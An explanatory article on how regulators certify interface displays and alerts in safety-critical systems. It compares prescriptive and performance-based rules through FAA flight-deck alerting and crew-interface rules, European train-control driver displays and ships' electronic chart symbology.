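# Performance-based and prescriptive certification of displays and alerts in safety-critical systems

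## What it means to certify an interface, and the kinds of rule

Certification is a formal finding by a regulator, or a body acting for it, that a design meets the applicable rules. Airliners, nuclear control rooms and many medical devices need this kind of approval before anyone may operate them. As part of the approval, the regulator examines the interface, meaning the displays that show operators the state of the machine and the alerts that call their attention to a fault.

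Regulators write rules for interfaces in two main ways. A prescriptive rule fixes a feature of the design, such as the colour of a warning light. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as the crew noticing the warning and responding correctly, and lets the designer decide how to achieve it. Aviation regulators have long had to choose between the two, and the same choice now arises for AI systems that a person has to watch and, if necessary, stop.

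### One engine fire, four rules

When an engine catches fire on an airliner, the crew have to notice the fire, work out which engine is burning, cut off its fuel and discharge the extinguisher. A regulator who wants the crew to do this correctly could write any of the four rules below. Their wording and figures are only illustrative.

| Rule | Means or ends | Target | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
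| Each engine must have a red fire light and a bell, of stated brightness and loudness | Means | Narrow | Prescriptive |
| Crews must identify the burning engine and begin the correct drill within ten seconds | Ends | Narrow | Performance-based |
| The maker must analyse the aircraft's hazards, document the analysis and act on it | Means | Broad | Management-based |
| The maker must supply an aircraft free of recognised hazards | Ends | Broad | General duty |

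The two middle columns come from a scheme that Coglianese (2019), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, presented to US pipeline regulators in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. The scheme separates rules that require an action ("means") from rules that require a result ("ends"). It also separates narrow ("micro") rules, which address one contributor to the harm, from broad ("macro") rules, which address the harm itself. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, uses the same scheme and illustrates the difference between narrow and broad rules with cars. The US road safety agency has hundreds of narrow standards for features such as lighting, braking and stability. For fuel economy, it sets one average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer decide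 what to do about weight, engine size and aerodynamics.

The light and the ten-second drill are both narrow requirements, since a crew missing a fire is only one of many possible causes of a crash. The hazard analysis is broad, and people mislabel it most often. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe this type of rule as a duty to plan towards a public goal, with freedom in how the firm reaches it. Some regulators call such rules performance-based because of that freedom, but the National Academies point out that they prescribe how a firm must manage itself and set no level of safety that it must reach. The confusion is harmful for interfaces because a maker can complete every required analysis and still ship a panel that crews misread.

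Each type of rule has a different difficulty. An inspector can check a red light with a meter in a few minutes, but the light is only indirectly related to the regulator's goal, that people survive the fire. A rule on crew response is closer to that goal, but someone has to measure the response, and performance-based rules have failed where regulators could not measure what they required. A hazard analysis suits outcomes that nobody can measure directly, provided that the regulator employs people able to judge the analysis. A general duty works mainly through penalties and lawsuits after the event, too late to help the victims of an air crash.

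These reasons are mostly untested. In The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese knew of no systematic comparison between uniform performance standards and rules that dictate the means for the same problem. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, still called the case for performance-based rules largely theoretical. Regulators also combine the types of rule. The National Academies committee studied pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore oil in the United States and the North Sea. Coglianese reports that it found regulators using all four types in every place it studied, and that the rules were about as dense in the North Sea as in the United States.

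### Presentation, alert behaviour and human performance

A rule about alerts can fix three different things, and calling the rule "prescriptive" does not settle which.

Presentation is the colour, sound, wording, symbols and position used to convey information. Alert behaviour covers when an alert comes on, which alert takes priority when several are active, what silences an alert and when it clears. Human performance is what people then do, including how fast they notice and whether they shut down the correct engine.

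If a rule covers only one of presentation, behaviour and human performance, a bad design can still comply. A rule on presentation alone might require a red light with the word FIRE on it. A light that comes on at every engine start, when a short burst of heat is normal, would comply. That is a nuisance alert, one that works as designed but that nobody needs in the situation, and after a few weeks the crew will stop looking at it. A rule on behaviour alone might require the alert to come on within five seconds of a fire and outrank every less urgent alert. A prompt, top-priority chime that no pilot can tell from the cabin call would comply. A rule on human performance alone would exclude both designs, if the test is good enough, and would leave colour and timing to the designer. The rule that governs alerts on the flight decks of large US aircraft contains elements of all three.

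Alert behaviour is also hard to classify on the axis of means and ends. "The alert must come on within five seconds of a fire" states a result for the engineer who designs the sensor, and any sensor that is fast enough will do. For the crew's response, the alert is only a means, one step towards shutting off the fuel. The same rule is therefore performance-based or prescriptive depending on whose performance is being considered. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of regulators and researchers, illustrates the general point with two aircraft rules that both state results. A rule to prevent injuries in crashes leaves a firm wide discretion, while a rule that engines have the power to reach cruising altitude quickly leaves it much less. When an interface is meant to get a person to act, the relevant result is the person's action.

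### Seeing in the dark and having lights

In May 1981 a Chevrolet Blazer left the road and hit a tree. Patricia Wood, who was in the front passenger seat without her seat belt on, became quadriplegic. She sued General Motors, claiming that the car should have had air bags. In *Wood v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether federal safety standards blocked her claim. One of her arguments was that the two could never conflict, because a lawsuit over a missing air bag creates a design standard (a prescriptive rule, in the terms used above), while federal law allowed the road safety agency to issue only performance standards.

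The court accepted the definitions. It illustrated them with an example from the Senate's report on the 1966 safety act, in which a building code sets the load a wall must bear and leaves the builder to choose the materials. It also agreed that her claim would create a design standard. But it rejected the conclusion, in part because the two kinds of standard are hard to separate in practice. The judges wrote that a rule that a driver must be able to see in the dark is "not very different" from a rule that the car must have lights. The federal standard on crash protection mixed the two kinds. It was nominally about how well a vehicle protects its occupants, but it offered three options for the Blazer, one of which was lap and shoulder belts with a warning system.

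The remark about lights was an aside in a dispute over which law governs, and it is easy to overinterpret. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, think the remark shows some lack of imagination. At some point it may be cheaper to give a car infrared vision than lamps. Such a car would satisfy the rule "see in the dark" but break the rule "have lights".

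The two rules also give different results for a car whose lamps are too dim to drive by, because the car still has lights. Neither the court nor its critics mention this case.

The performance-based rule gives designers extra freedom only if makers can feasibly build a design today that achieves the result but that the prescriptive rule forbids. The infrared car will be such a design once it is affordable. The performance-based rule gives the public extra protection only if makers can feasibly build a design today that the prescriptive rule admits but that fails to achieve the result, such as the car with dim lamps. If makers can build neither kind of design, the two rules pass and fail the same products.

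A special case is a performance standard that only one design can meet. For example, a rule might require 99 crews in 100 to identify the burning engine within two seconds, when only a red light inside the fuel shut-off handle achieves this. The designer would have no more choice than under a rule that names the handle light. The White House budget office, which reviews US regulations, calls it "misleading and inappropriate" to describe such a standard as a performance standard, as Bennear and Coglianese report in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese says, more narrowly, that the two kinds of rule offer the same flexibility if only one method works "at the present time". Somebody may later build a different display that meets the standard, and the performance-based rule would allow it without amendment.

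Even today the two rules would require different evidence. An inspector can check the handle light by looking at the handle, but someone has to time crews in a simulator to check the two-second requirement.

Much of the content of a performance-based rule lies in that evidence. Montgomery and colleagues, following earlier work by the economist David Hemenway, divide such a rule into a requirement, a criterion and a test. In the fire example, the requirement is that crews deal with a fire promptly, the criterion is the ten seconds, and the test is the simulator trial, including which crews take part and whether they know that a fire is coming. Without the criterion and the test, the rule is close to "Be safe," which one of the paper's authors often heard described in the corridors of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the purest performance standard of all. But a very detailed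 test makes the rule more prescriptive again. Coglianese and colleagues describe broad safety targets for nuclear plants that come with strict rules on how to model the plant, which reduce the operator's discretion. They conclude that most rules fall on a spectrum between the pure types.

### Binding rules and accepted means of compliance

Regulations are binding. Regulators also publish a great deal of non-binding guidance, and in certification the most important part covers means of compliance, the methods a regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. For example, a rule might require that crews can detect a fire alert in any lighting, and the regulator might advise that a red light of a certain brightness, within a certain angle of the pilot's line of sight, will satisfy it. A manufacturer may propose an alternative but must persuade the regulator that it works.

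Performance-based rules often come with prescriptive guidance. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a research paper for the British government, finds that regulators rarely use a pure version of either approach and that they may pair goals with non-binding guidelines and "safe harbours", methods that a firm can follow without fear of penalty. This helps firms that cannot afford to work out their own solution. But Coglianese and colleagues observe that the guidance usually takes the prescriptive form that the performance standard was supposed to replace. The law permits alternatives, but a flight-deck design team with a deadline will copy the light in the guidance rather than pay to prove that another design meets the standard.

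Some prescriptive rules have an equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the specified design if it can demonstrate comparable performance. Such a rule can be very similar in practice to a performance-based rule with one commonly used means of compliance. In both cases, a firm with an unusual display carries the burden of proof, and its freedom depends on how much proof the regulator requires.

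### The certification basis, and why old rules survive

Rules change while designs stay in production for decades, so each design has its own certification basis, which is the set of rules it must meet, each in the version of a particular date. The basis may include special conditions, which are rules the regulator writes for that design alone because the general rules do not cover its new features. For example, if a maker wanted to announce fires through a vibrating seat, and the general rules covered only lights and sounds, the FAA could write a special condition on how strong and how distinct the vibration must be.

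Changed designs are the harder case. When the FAA approves an aircraft design, it issues a type certificate, which records the rules the design met. An earlier version of section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, *Designation of applicable regulations*, generally let a maker changing a design choose between those original rules and the current ones. Makers could therefore modify an aircraft step by step under old rules. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) attributes the 2000 reform to these small changes, which had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

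The reform made current rules the starting point by requiring the "changed product" to comply with them. That phrase seems to mean the whole aircraft, and the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed it. The FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* now requires the maker to show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the rules in force on the date of application.

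Even that has exceptions. According to the FAA, the reform aimed to apply the latest standards to significant changes as far as practical. Lesser changes can stay under older rules, as can any area that the change does not affect and any affected area where the FAA finds that the newer rule would not materially improve safety or would be impractical. The FAA limits how old those rules may be. Light aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds have a more lenient regime, in which the original rules are the default. At the other extreme, the FAA's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000) obliges the maker to apply for a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate substantially the whole design again. The 21.101 process is intricate enough to have its own guidance, the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016).

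When a manufacturer puts larger engines on an airliner whose type certificate is forty years old, the engines and their fire detectors must meet today's rules. The alert panel must meet them only if the FAA counts it as an affected area. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* says that areas outside the change "need not be resubstantiated". Leaving the panel as it was can be defended on safety grounds as well as cost, because pilots who fly both versions of the aircraft will get the same alerts in both. But it is much easier to identify the hardware a change affects than to determine its effect on a crew's attention. A new alert competes with all the old ones, and how quickly a pilot responds to the fire bell depends partly on which other alerts are sounding.

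## Rules that fix how alerts look and behave

Section 25.1322 of the US aviation regulations governs alerts on the flight decks of large aircraft. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) replaced the section's 1977 text, which was written for separate coloured lights, and harmonised the wording with that of the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The new text applies to designs submitted for approval after it took effect on 3 January 2011, and to some changes to older designs.

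The FAA published the rule with its answers to eighteen commenters, including Boeing, Airbus, Cessna and EASA. All of them generally supported the rewrite, but their main concern was colour, so the FAA had to explain why a regulator should decide the colour of lights.

### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

Section 25.1322 mixes prescriptive and performance-based requirements, sometimes within one sentence. In the last column of the table, a requirement counts as a result only if it concerns what the crew can do.

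| Paragraph | Requirement | What it governs | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Alerts must give the crew the information to identify the problem and determine what to do | Human performance | Result |
| (a)(2) | The crew must be able to detect and understand alerts easily in all foreseeable conditions | Human performance | Result |
| (a)(3) | Alerts must disappear when the condition ends | Alert behaviour | Prescriptive |
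| (b) | Alerts must follow a ranking of warning, caution and advisory | Alert behaviour | Prescriptive |
| (c) | Warnings and cautions must use at least two senses, and the crew must be able to silence them | Presentation and behaviour | Prescriptive |
| (d) | The design must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts | Alert behaviour | Mixed |
| (e) | Warnings are red, cautions amber or yellow, advisories any colour except red or green | Presentation | Prescriptive |
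| (f) | Other uses of red, amber and yellow must be limited and must not harm alerting | Presentation | Mixed |

Paragraph (a) is the most performance-based part. For example, an engine-fire alert has to tell the crew enough to identify the fire and decide what to do. Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association complained that the draft phrase "determine corrective action" could mean that the display must show instructions, that the alert must choose the action, or that the crew must choose it. They wanted the alert to "help" the crew decide. The FAA reworded the paragraph but left out "help" because the word would weaken the duty to supply enough information for an informed decision.

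The crew must also be able to detect and understand an alert easily when several are active at once. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for this, such as a response time or the share of crews who must succeed. In the terms used earlier for performance-based rules, it states a requirement but gives no criterion or test.

Airbus asked the FAA to allow some tolerance in the requirement to remove an alert when its condition ends, notably for cases where the aircraft has lost the data needed to tell whether the condition has ended. The FAA refused because it knew of no situation that would justify keeping an alert after its condition had ended. It added that if an alert persists because data are missing, the pilot should usually assume that the condition persists too.

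Paragraph (b) defines the three categories by what the crew must do and how soon. A warning, such as one for an engine fire, requires the crew to be aware of it and respond immediately. A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. An inspector can easily see whether a flight deck has three categories, but classifying a given fault as a caution requires judging how long the crew can safely wait to respond.

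Paragraph (c) requires warnings and cautions to attract attention through at least two of sight, hearing and touch. The maker chooses the combination. Cessna thought one sense was enough for some cautions, but the FAA kept the requirement with support from the US accident investigators, reasoning that both categories need immediate awareness and that a second cue makes awareness more likely. The maker must also rank alerts within a category where necessary, so that a warning that needs a response within seconds comes before an ordinary one. The crew must be able to acknowledge and silence each cue unless it has to be continuous.

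Paragraph (d) covers nuisance alerts and false alerts, which come on when the condition does not exist. It requires makers to "prevent" inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, so a fire light that comes on at every engine start would not comply. EASA and Cessna doubted that anyone could prevent such alerts completely. The FAA replied that it wanted makers to build in preventive features from the start, which is a milder demand than "prevent" suggests. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, feared that "minimise" would become a standard that kept changing. The FAA agreed that it would, because it will expect makers to use better methods as they appear.

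The paragraph also requires a way to suppress a bell or flashing light that interferes with safe flying because the alerting function has failed. The control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could operate it by accident or from habit, and the flight deck must show unmistakably that the alert is off. These are detailed design instructions, each meant to prevent a particular human mistake.

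### The disputes over colour

Airbus wanted an exception for red failure flags on the main flight and navigation displays. It argued that some failures need an immediate response only in certain operations, and that the colour has to allow for the worst case. The FAA objected that pilots would then have to work out whether a red flag required immediate action, which would take time and could lead to mistakes. The agency added that manufacturers were already building alerting systems with enough logic to determine when an alert is needed. Such logic might keep a flag from turning red when nobody has to act.

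Airbus also used yellow extensively for purposes other than alerting. The FAA cited research in which people often confused yellow with amber, and noted that yellow already marked the cautionary range on some instruments. It still allowed Airbus to keep using yellow for normal states, provided the use is limited and Airbus can show that it does not harm alerting.

The FAA proposed to ban red, amber, yellow and green for advisories, but dropped the ban on amber and yellow after Boeing and Airbus opposed it. Boeing already used amber for both cautions and advisories. The manufacturers said they knew of no incident or accident caused by a crew's failure to tell a caution from an advisory. They also argued that usable colours were scarce, that the practice was widespread, and that a crew might not recognise an advisory in some other colour as a sign of anything abnormal. Boeing suggested requiring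 instead that crews can readily distinguish the categories. The FAA accepted these reasons and moved its preference for a separate advisory colour into guidance. A manufacturer that uses amber for both must make the difference easy to see in another way. For amber and yellow, a performance requirement thus replaced the draft's prescriptive rule, with prescriptive advice kept as guidance.

Boeing then asked the FAA to reserve the advisory colour as well, so that nobody could use it for anything else. The FAA refused because this would have put an unequal burden on companies that had followed its earlier advice to give advisories a colour of their own. Its guidance recommends no more than six colours on a flight deck. Boeing, with red for warnings and amber for all other alerts, would have had four left for other information, while those companies would have had three.

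Green remained prohibited for advisories, although Cessna wanted to use it, because alerts indicate abnormal conditions and the FAA's guidance associates green with normal operation.

The last large dispute was about maps, because weather displays use red and amber for storms and terrain displays use them for high ground. Airbus asked for an explicit exception. The FAA would not write one into the rule, but it found that weather radar and terrain displays comply anyway, because pilots have a demonstrated need for the colours and the displays do not harm alerting. WSI, a supplier of aviation weather data, complained that every designer would interpret "adversely affect" differently, which would delay proven technology or produce a variety of displays. The FAA replied that alert colours on a map are harmful if they make it harder for the crew to detect an alert or identify the abnormal condition,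 or if they slow the crew's response or choice of action. Because so many factors are involved, the FAA expected that applicants would usually need simulator or flight tests with pilots.

These decisions do not follow from one principle, because the FAA refused two meanings for red but accepted two for amber. The best defence of the difference is that a pilot who mistakes a warning for a less urgent alert may respond too late, while neither a caution nor an advisory demands an immediate response. But that defence depends on the consequences of misreading an alert, and Boeing and Airbus relied on the same kind of consideration when they pointed to the lack of known incidents.

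### The case for fixing the presentation

The usual argument for prescription starts from the claim that a colour keeps its meaning only if every supplier respects it. Suppose the supplier of a route-planning screen puts a red logo in the corner. The screen could pass any test of its own function, but the logo makes the fire warning less effective because pilots have learned to ignore a red object. The FAA calls this desensitisation, and expects it to add to processing time, workload and confusion. The supplier has little reason to look for harm to another supplier's alert, and a short trial might miss an effect that builds up over months. A rule on performance alone may therefore not be enough, unless the test covers the whole flight deck and uses pilots who have worked with it for some time.

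The objection to prescribing colours is that an aircraft manufacturer can write a colour scheme into its suppliers' contracts without any help from the law. The FAA itself leaves the use of green and magenta on weather displays to the manufacturer's own "color philosophy". If red only needs to mean one thing on a given flight deck, a rule requiring consistency would be enough, and each manufacturer could decide what red means. The objection loses some force where other firms add equipment years later under separate approvals, because with a published convention they don't have to work out the original manufacturer's scheme. But that doesn't explain why red should mean the same thing on Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

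The usual reason for fixing how alerts look and behave is that people move between products. A pilot who has spent ten years treating red as an emergency will bring that habit to the next aircraft, where it becomes a hazard if red means "autopilot engaged". No single manufacturer can prevent this, because the hazard comes from the difference between two designs, each of which might be excellent on its own.

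However, airline pilots train for each type they fly and can learn a new colour along with everything else that differs. Uniform colours also leave most of those differences in place, including where the fire handle is and what the drill requires. The colours are only partly uniform anyway, since amber can mean a caution on one flight deck and either a caution or an advisory on another, and older designs can keep older alerting rules, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. Training weakens the case for uniform colours, though probably less than it seems, because the worry is about a tired pilot at night who reacts before thinking. The case also depends on how often people move between systems. Uniformity matters a good deal for a ship's officer who joins an unfamiliar vessel, but hardly at all for an operator who spends a career in one control room.

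The remaining premise, that inspection is cheap and predictable, is true in clear-cut cases. A manufacturer knows before building anything that a blue engine-fire warning on an ordinary colour display will fail inspection, and it does not need to hire pilots to prove it.

The savings are smaller when a company wants yellow for a normal state or red on a new kind of map, because it then faces the simulator tests that the FAA described to WSI. Many head-up displays, which project information into the pilot's forward view, have only one colour. The rule lets them use other visual coding, and the FAA declined to prescribe which, but the coding must still distinguish all three alert categories. Boeing argued that an alert repeated on a head-up display need not show its category if the panel below does. The prescribed colours could not settle this dispute. The FAA disagreed with Boeing because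 it does not expect a pilot looking through the head-up display to scan the panel too.

Colour also affects safety only through users' habits, so the convention has to suit those habits. Together, the premises make a good case for fixing a small set of conventions that many suppliers share and many people carry from product to product. They give much less support to fixing the layout of a whole screen, although regulators of trains and ships have done so.

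### The train driver's display

The European Train Control System (ETCS) tells the driver how fast the train may go and applies the brakes if it goes too fast. Each cab has a screen called the Driver Machine Interface, which European rail law covers in a "List of mandatory specifications", as reproduced on the legal-text site Lexploria. For one generation of the equipment, the list names UNISIG's *FIS for the Man-Machine Interface* (2023), which six suppliers, including Siemens and Alstom, own jointly. For the next, it names a specification from the European Railway Agency (ERA).

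The European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, a chapter of ERA's *Generic ETCS Driver's Handbook* (2025), shows how much is fixed. The screen has lettered areas, including A for the distance to the next target, B for speed and D for planning. The symbols are numbered, and most have an assigned cell or group of cells. The operating mode alone has 24 symbols, and the one for full supervision always appears in cell B7. A button that the driver can press looks slightly raised and has a border. If the driver types a value outside the permitted range, the field shows four red plus signs.

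Colour and sound depend on the train's speed. Suppose the limit is 140 km/h and the train must slow to 60 km/h within 760 metres. The part of the speed gauge between 60 and 140 turns yellow. If the driver exceeds 140, the band above the limit turns orange and a sound plays once. A second sound plays continuously if the train passes a higher warning threshold. At the intervention speed, the band turns red and the equipment applies the service brake.

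These requirements all cover how information is presented and how alerts behave. For human performance, the handbook makes the driver responsible, who "shall observe the displayed information" and react as the operating rules require. Section 25.1322 at least requires the manufacturer to ensure that crews can detect and understand an alert.

Flight decks give amber and yellow the same meaning because people confuse them, but the train display gives yellow and neighbouring orange different meanings on the same gauge, with a sound to help separate them. Yellow on that display accompanies ordinary braking, while a pilot would take it for a caution. The conflict does no harm because pilots and train drivers do not use each other's displays, which suggests that the exact choice of colour often matters less than agreement among the people who will use it. It also means that an industry's agreement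 on a convention is poor evidence that the convention is the best available.

*Ergonomic arrangements of GSM-R information* (2015), from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, covers the railway radio information shown on the same family of displays. It lists four reasons for the uniformity: coherent presentation across ETCS and the older national systems, compatibility with the specifications that let trains cross borders, a lower risk of incorrect operation by drivers, and cheaper training. The last two apply the premise about people moving between products to drivers. Cross-border travel is a further reason, which aviation mostly lacks, because the screen has to present information from track equipment that another company built in another country.

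Even so, the display is not the same everywhere. The handbook describes one layout for touch screens and another with physical keys. A small square that grows as the train nears the start of a braking curve appears only where the national settings call for it, and under some older national systems the position of certain symbols is unspecified. Britain measures train speed in miles per hour, so *ERTMS/ETCS DMI National Requirements*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, adds rules for showing and rounding it. ERA's document takes precedence over BSI's *Railway applications. Driver's cab. Design of displays for heavy rail vehicles* wherever the two conflict over the ETCS display, and the BSI standard notes discrepancies that ERA is expected to resolve. Somebody has to maintain a detailed prescription, and the work grows with the number of features it specifies.

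### Ships' electronic charts

Large ships navigate with an Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS). To be approved, an ECDIS must follow the colours and symbols in the "presentation library" of the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which coordinates the national offices that make charts. Canada and Germany developed the specifications together in the 1990s.

The familiar reason for the uniformity is that a mariner should understand a symbol instantly on any bridge. A second reason, which has no close parallel on the flight deck, is that the hydrographic offices that supply the chart data consider it their right and responsibility to see that ships display it correctly. If a manufacturer drew a wreck so faintly that an officer missed it, the office's survey of the wreck would be wasted.

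The library consists of rules and digital files. According to a draft of IHO's *S-52 Presentation Library Edition 4.0.0*, the files containing the symbols and the tables for choosing among them are the authoritative statement of the library's contents. A manufacturer therefore has much less to interpret than a designer working from a rule that cautions must be "amber or yellow".

Some requirements give choices to the user. Edition 4.0.0 required that officers be able to turn the symbol for isolated dangers in shallow water on and off, a feature that manufacturers could previously leave out. The IHO said the change was meant to give mariners flexibility when working in shoal areas.

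The same edition changed what officers see. gCaptain's *UKHO Calls for Ship Owners to Liaise with ECDIS Manufacturers*, a trade-press report on the British hydrographic office, described a chart that shows the names of fairways and anchorages directly, and details of lights and buoys when the cursor passes over them. Officers previously had to look up this information in a text report. Existing systems were expected to need the new library within twelve months. Aviation, by contrast, usually leaves older aircraft under their old rules. Replacing a library across a fleet lets the symbols improve while staying uniform, but every officer must relearn some of them at about the same time.

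### Whether uniform displays reduce errors

The lower risk of incorrect operation in CENELEC's standard and the mariner's instant recognition are stated aims rather than measured results. The FAA forecast that its rule would avoid about ten serious injuries over twenty years, a benefit worth $4.4 million in present value, against costs of $4.1 million. That forecast covered all of section 25.1322, and a modest error in either figure could make the costs exceed the benefits.

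Boeing and Airbus said they knew of no accident or incident caused by a crew failing to tell cautions from advisories, although amber was in use for both. This claim comes closer to operating experience, and it counts against strict uniformity. But it covers only the two less urgent categories, and it would miss any confusion that crews corrected before anyone wrote a report.

Accident statistics would be hard to use for the larger question. A railway that installs ETCS gets a uniform display and automatic braking together, so the brakes alone might explain any later drop in overspeed accidents. Ships offer a limited comparison. Makers of unofficial electronic charts have been free to choose their own symbols, but they generally imitated the traditional paper chart, so their products varied less than they could have. This counts against the need for a mandate, at least where makers can copy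 an older convention.

A simulator trial could isolate the effect of uniformity. Experimenters would train drivers on one display, then switch half of them to a second display that works equally well for beginners but uses different colours and positions, and keep the rest on the first. Any extra errors in the group that switched would indicate how many errors uniformity prevents. The trial would have to run long enough to show whether those errors fade after a day's practice or return when something goes wrong.

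## Rules that state what the crew must be able to do

Section 25.1302 of the US aviation regulations applies to the same large aircraft as section 25.1322, but it mentions no colours, sounds or symbols. The FAA introduced it in a 2013 rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, to reduce the errors that flight-deck design leads pilots to make and to help pilots deal with the errors they still make. An FAA advisory circular with the same title, issued the same day, explains what each clause means and how a manufacturer can comply.

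Europe has a nearly identical rule, CS 25.1302. Both rules follow the recommendations of a working group of regulators, manufacturers and pilots, which reported in 2004. The FAA dates the European rule to 2006, but EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* set a deadline of 20 May 2007 for reactions to the draft, so 2006 is probably too early.

### The requirements, clause by clause

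The rule requires the manufacturer to show that trained, qualified pilots can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment they use from their seats. The FAA explains in the circular that pilots must be able to perform these tasks accurately enough, in time and without unduly disturbing other tasks, in emergencies as well as in normal flight. The manufacturer must also consider each item together with the rest of the flight deck, so a new map would fail if its symbols contradicted those on the screen beside it.

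Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that pilots need for those tasks. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 15/2004* (2004), the proposal for the European rule, included this seemingly obvious requirement because no existing rule contained it.

Paragraph (b) requires controls and information to be clear and unambiguous, with a resolution and precision that suit the task. Too much precision can be as bad as too little, since a fuel reading in grams would be hard to take in at a glance. Access must suit the urgency, frequency and duration of the task, so an emergency control should take few steps to reach, while a rarely used setting can sit deep in a menu. Pilots must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had wherever safety depends on it.

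Paragraph (c) requires the equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene. The regulators had automation in mind, because pilots' confusion about which mode a system was in had contributed to accidents. An autopilot, for example, may respond differently to the same selection depending on the mode already active. Pilots need to know what it is doing and what it will do next, but they don't need to understand its software.

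Paragraph (d) requires the equipment to help pilots manage their errors "to the extent practicable", on the assumption that even good pilots with good equipment make them. A designer can provide an undo function, make the effects of an error obvious while keeping the aircraft safe, put a guard over a switch, or have the software reject an impossible radio frequency. But the FAA does not want so many guards on the engine shut-off that a crew cannot use it in time.

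All these requirements describe a design in relation to its user. For example, nobody can judge whether a label is clear without knowing who will read it and for what task.

### What the rule excludes

Paragraph (d) does not cover clumsy manual flying, malice, recklessness, or acts done under violence or threat. The draft European text also excludes manual flying skill, but instead of listing the other exclusions, it assumes that the crew is "acting in good faith". Britain's aviation authority thought those words unnecessary, but EASA kept them to limit the rule's scope. The FAA considers the two versions to have the same effect.

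A deliberate act can still count as an error. The FAA's example is a crew that ignores a genuine alert because they take it for a nuisance alert. Cessna thought the rule should focus on reducing nuisance alerts, and Mitsubishi wanted to delete the example and rely on section 25.1322. The FAA kept it because frequent nuisance alerts are a design fault that leads crews to make this mistake. That seems right, because section 25.1322 deals with the unnecessary alerts, while section 25.1302 also requires the manufacturer to consider what happens once pilots stop believing them.

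The rule does not require the manufacturer to make up for poor training. It also does not cover portable tablets that pilots bring aboard, which are not part of the approved design, even when they show information that conflicts with the installed displays.

### The error-based rule that regulators rejected

The working group spent more than a year on a different draft that focused on crew error. It would have required manufacturers to avoid errors, or help crews detect and recover from them, whatever design feature caused them. EASA saw advantages in this draft because it would have covered every kind of bad design and given manufacturers several ways to comply.

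It also saw serious problems with the draft, part of which required manufacturers to prove that errors could not occur. The draft seemed to regulate pilots instead of equipment, and it encouraged manufacturers to calculate the probability of an error, although there was no agreed method for doing so. The group settled on a list of design qualities known to affect errors and kept some of the error-based approach in paragraph (d). EASA acknowledged that the list might leave "holes" that the broader rule would have covered.

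The demand for proof that errors cannot occur was a drafting problem. A rule could instead limit the errors that crews make in a specified trial, much as the illustrative fire rule set a limit of ten seconds. The lack of a way to measure errors is harder to overcome. In the circular, the FAA states that no validated method reliably predicts the probability of crew error, and that setting criteria for how often errors may occur in evaluations is not feasible. Section 25.1302 is therefore only partly performance-based. It opens by stating what crews must be able to do, but most of what follows describes the equipment that should make it possible.

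### A touchscreen for flight plan entry

Suppose a manufacturer wants pilots to enter flight plans on a touchscreen instead of a keypad. A flight plan includes a list of waypoints, or named positions, that the autopilot can follow. The product and its trial results are fictional, but the steps come from the FAA's circular.

The manufacturer first lists the equipment, then keeps only the items pilots interact with. It keeps the touchscreen, its brightness knob and the map that shows the route, and removes the cooling fan.

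The manufacturer then states what each item is for and what pilots will do with it. For example, it could say that pilots enter, check, change and activate a route, then list the individual tasks, such as choosing between two waypoints with the same name. "Enhances situation awareness" would be too vague, because many different displays do that. The manufacturer should also record which decisions pilots will base on the screen and what other information it expects them to use.

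Next it judges novelty, complexity and integration. Touch entry is new to this flight deck and changes how pilots work, so novelty is high. Complexity depends on factors such as how many items the screen shows and whether one control has several functions. Integration is high because a wrong entry can reach the autopilot. The FAA expects more rigorous evidence as the three increase, though a new but simple feature will probably need less than a new and complex one. The brightness knob, which the manufacturer copied from an approved aircraft, is low on all three.

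The manufacturer now works out which rules apply to each item and proposes a means of compliance for each combination. A few entries might look like this:

| What the manufacturer must show | Rule | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots can identify and use the brightness knob | 25.1302(b) | Statement of similarity to the approved aircraft |
| Colours and labels agree with the rest of the flight deck | 25.1302(b) | Design description, with drawings |
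| Pilots from 1.58 to 1.91 metres tall can reach every key | 25.777 | Computer analysis, then a mock-up |
| Pilots can press the right key in turbulence | 25.1302(b) | Tests, since analysis alone is not enough for a new type of control |
| Pilots know what the aircraft will do when they activate a route | 25.1302(c) | Simulator evaluation |
| Pilots notice and correct a wrong waypoint | 25.1302(d) | Simulator evaluation, then a simulator test |

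Showing compliance by similarity to earlier designs takes the least effort, but two features that worked well on separate aircraft may clash on the same flight deck. A test is more formal than an evaluation. It requires equipment that conforms to the design awaiting approval, and the certifying official attends, whereas an evaluation can use a prototype and the official is generally absent.

The manufacturer should discuss the tasks, the applicable rules and the chosen methods with the FAA early, because the agency has to agree which trials will count towards approval. The certification plan then records all three.

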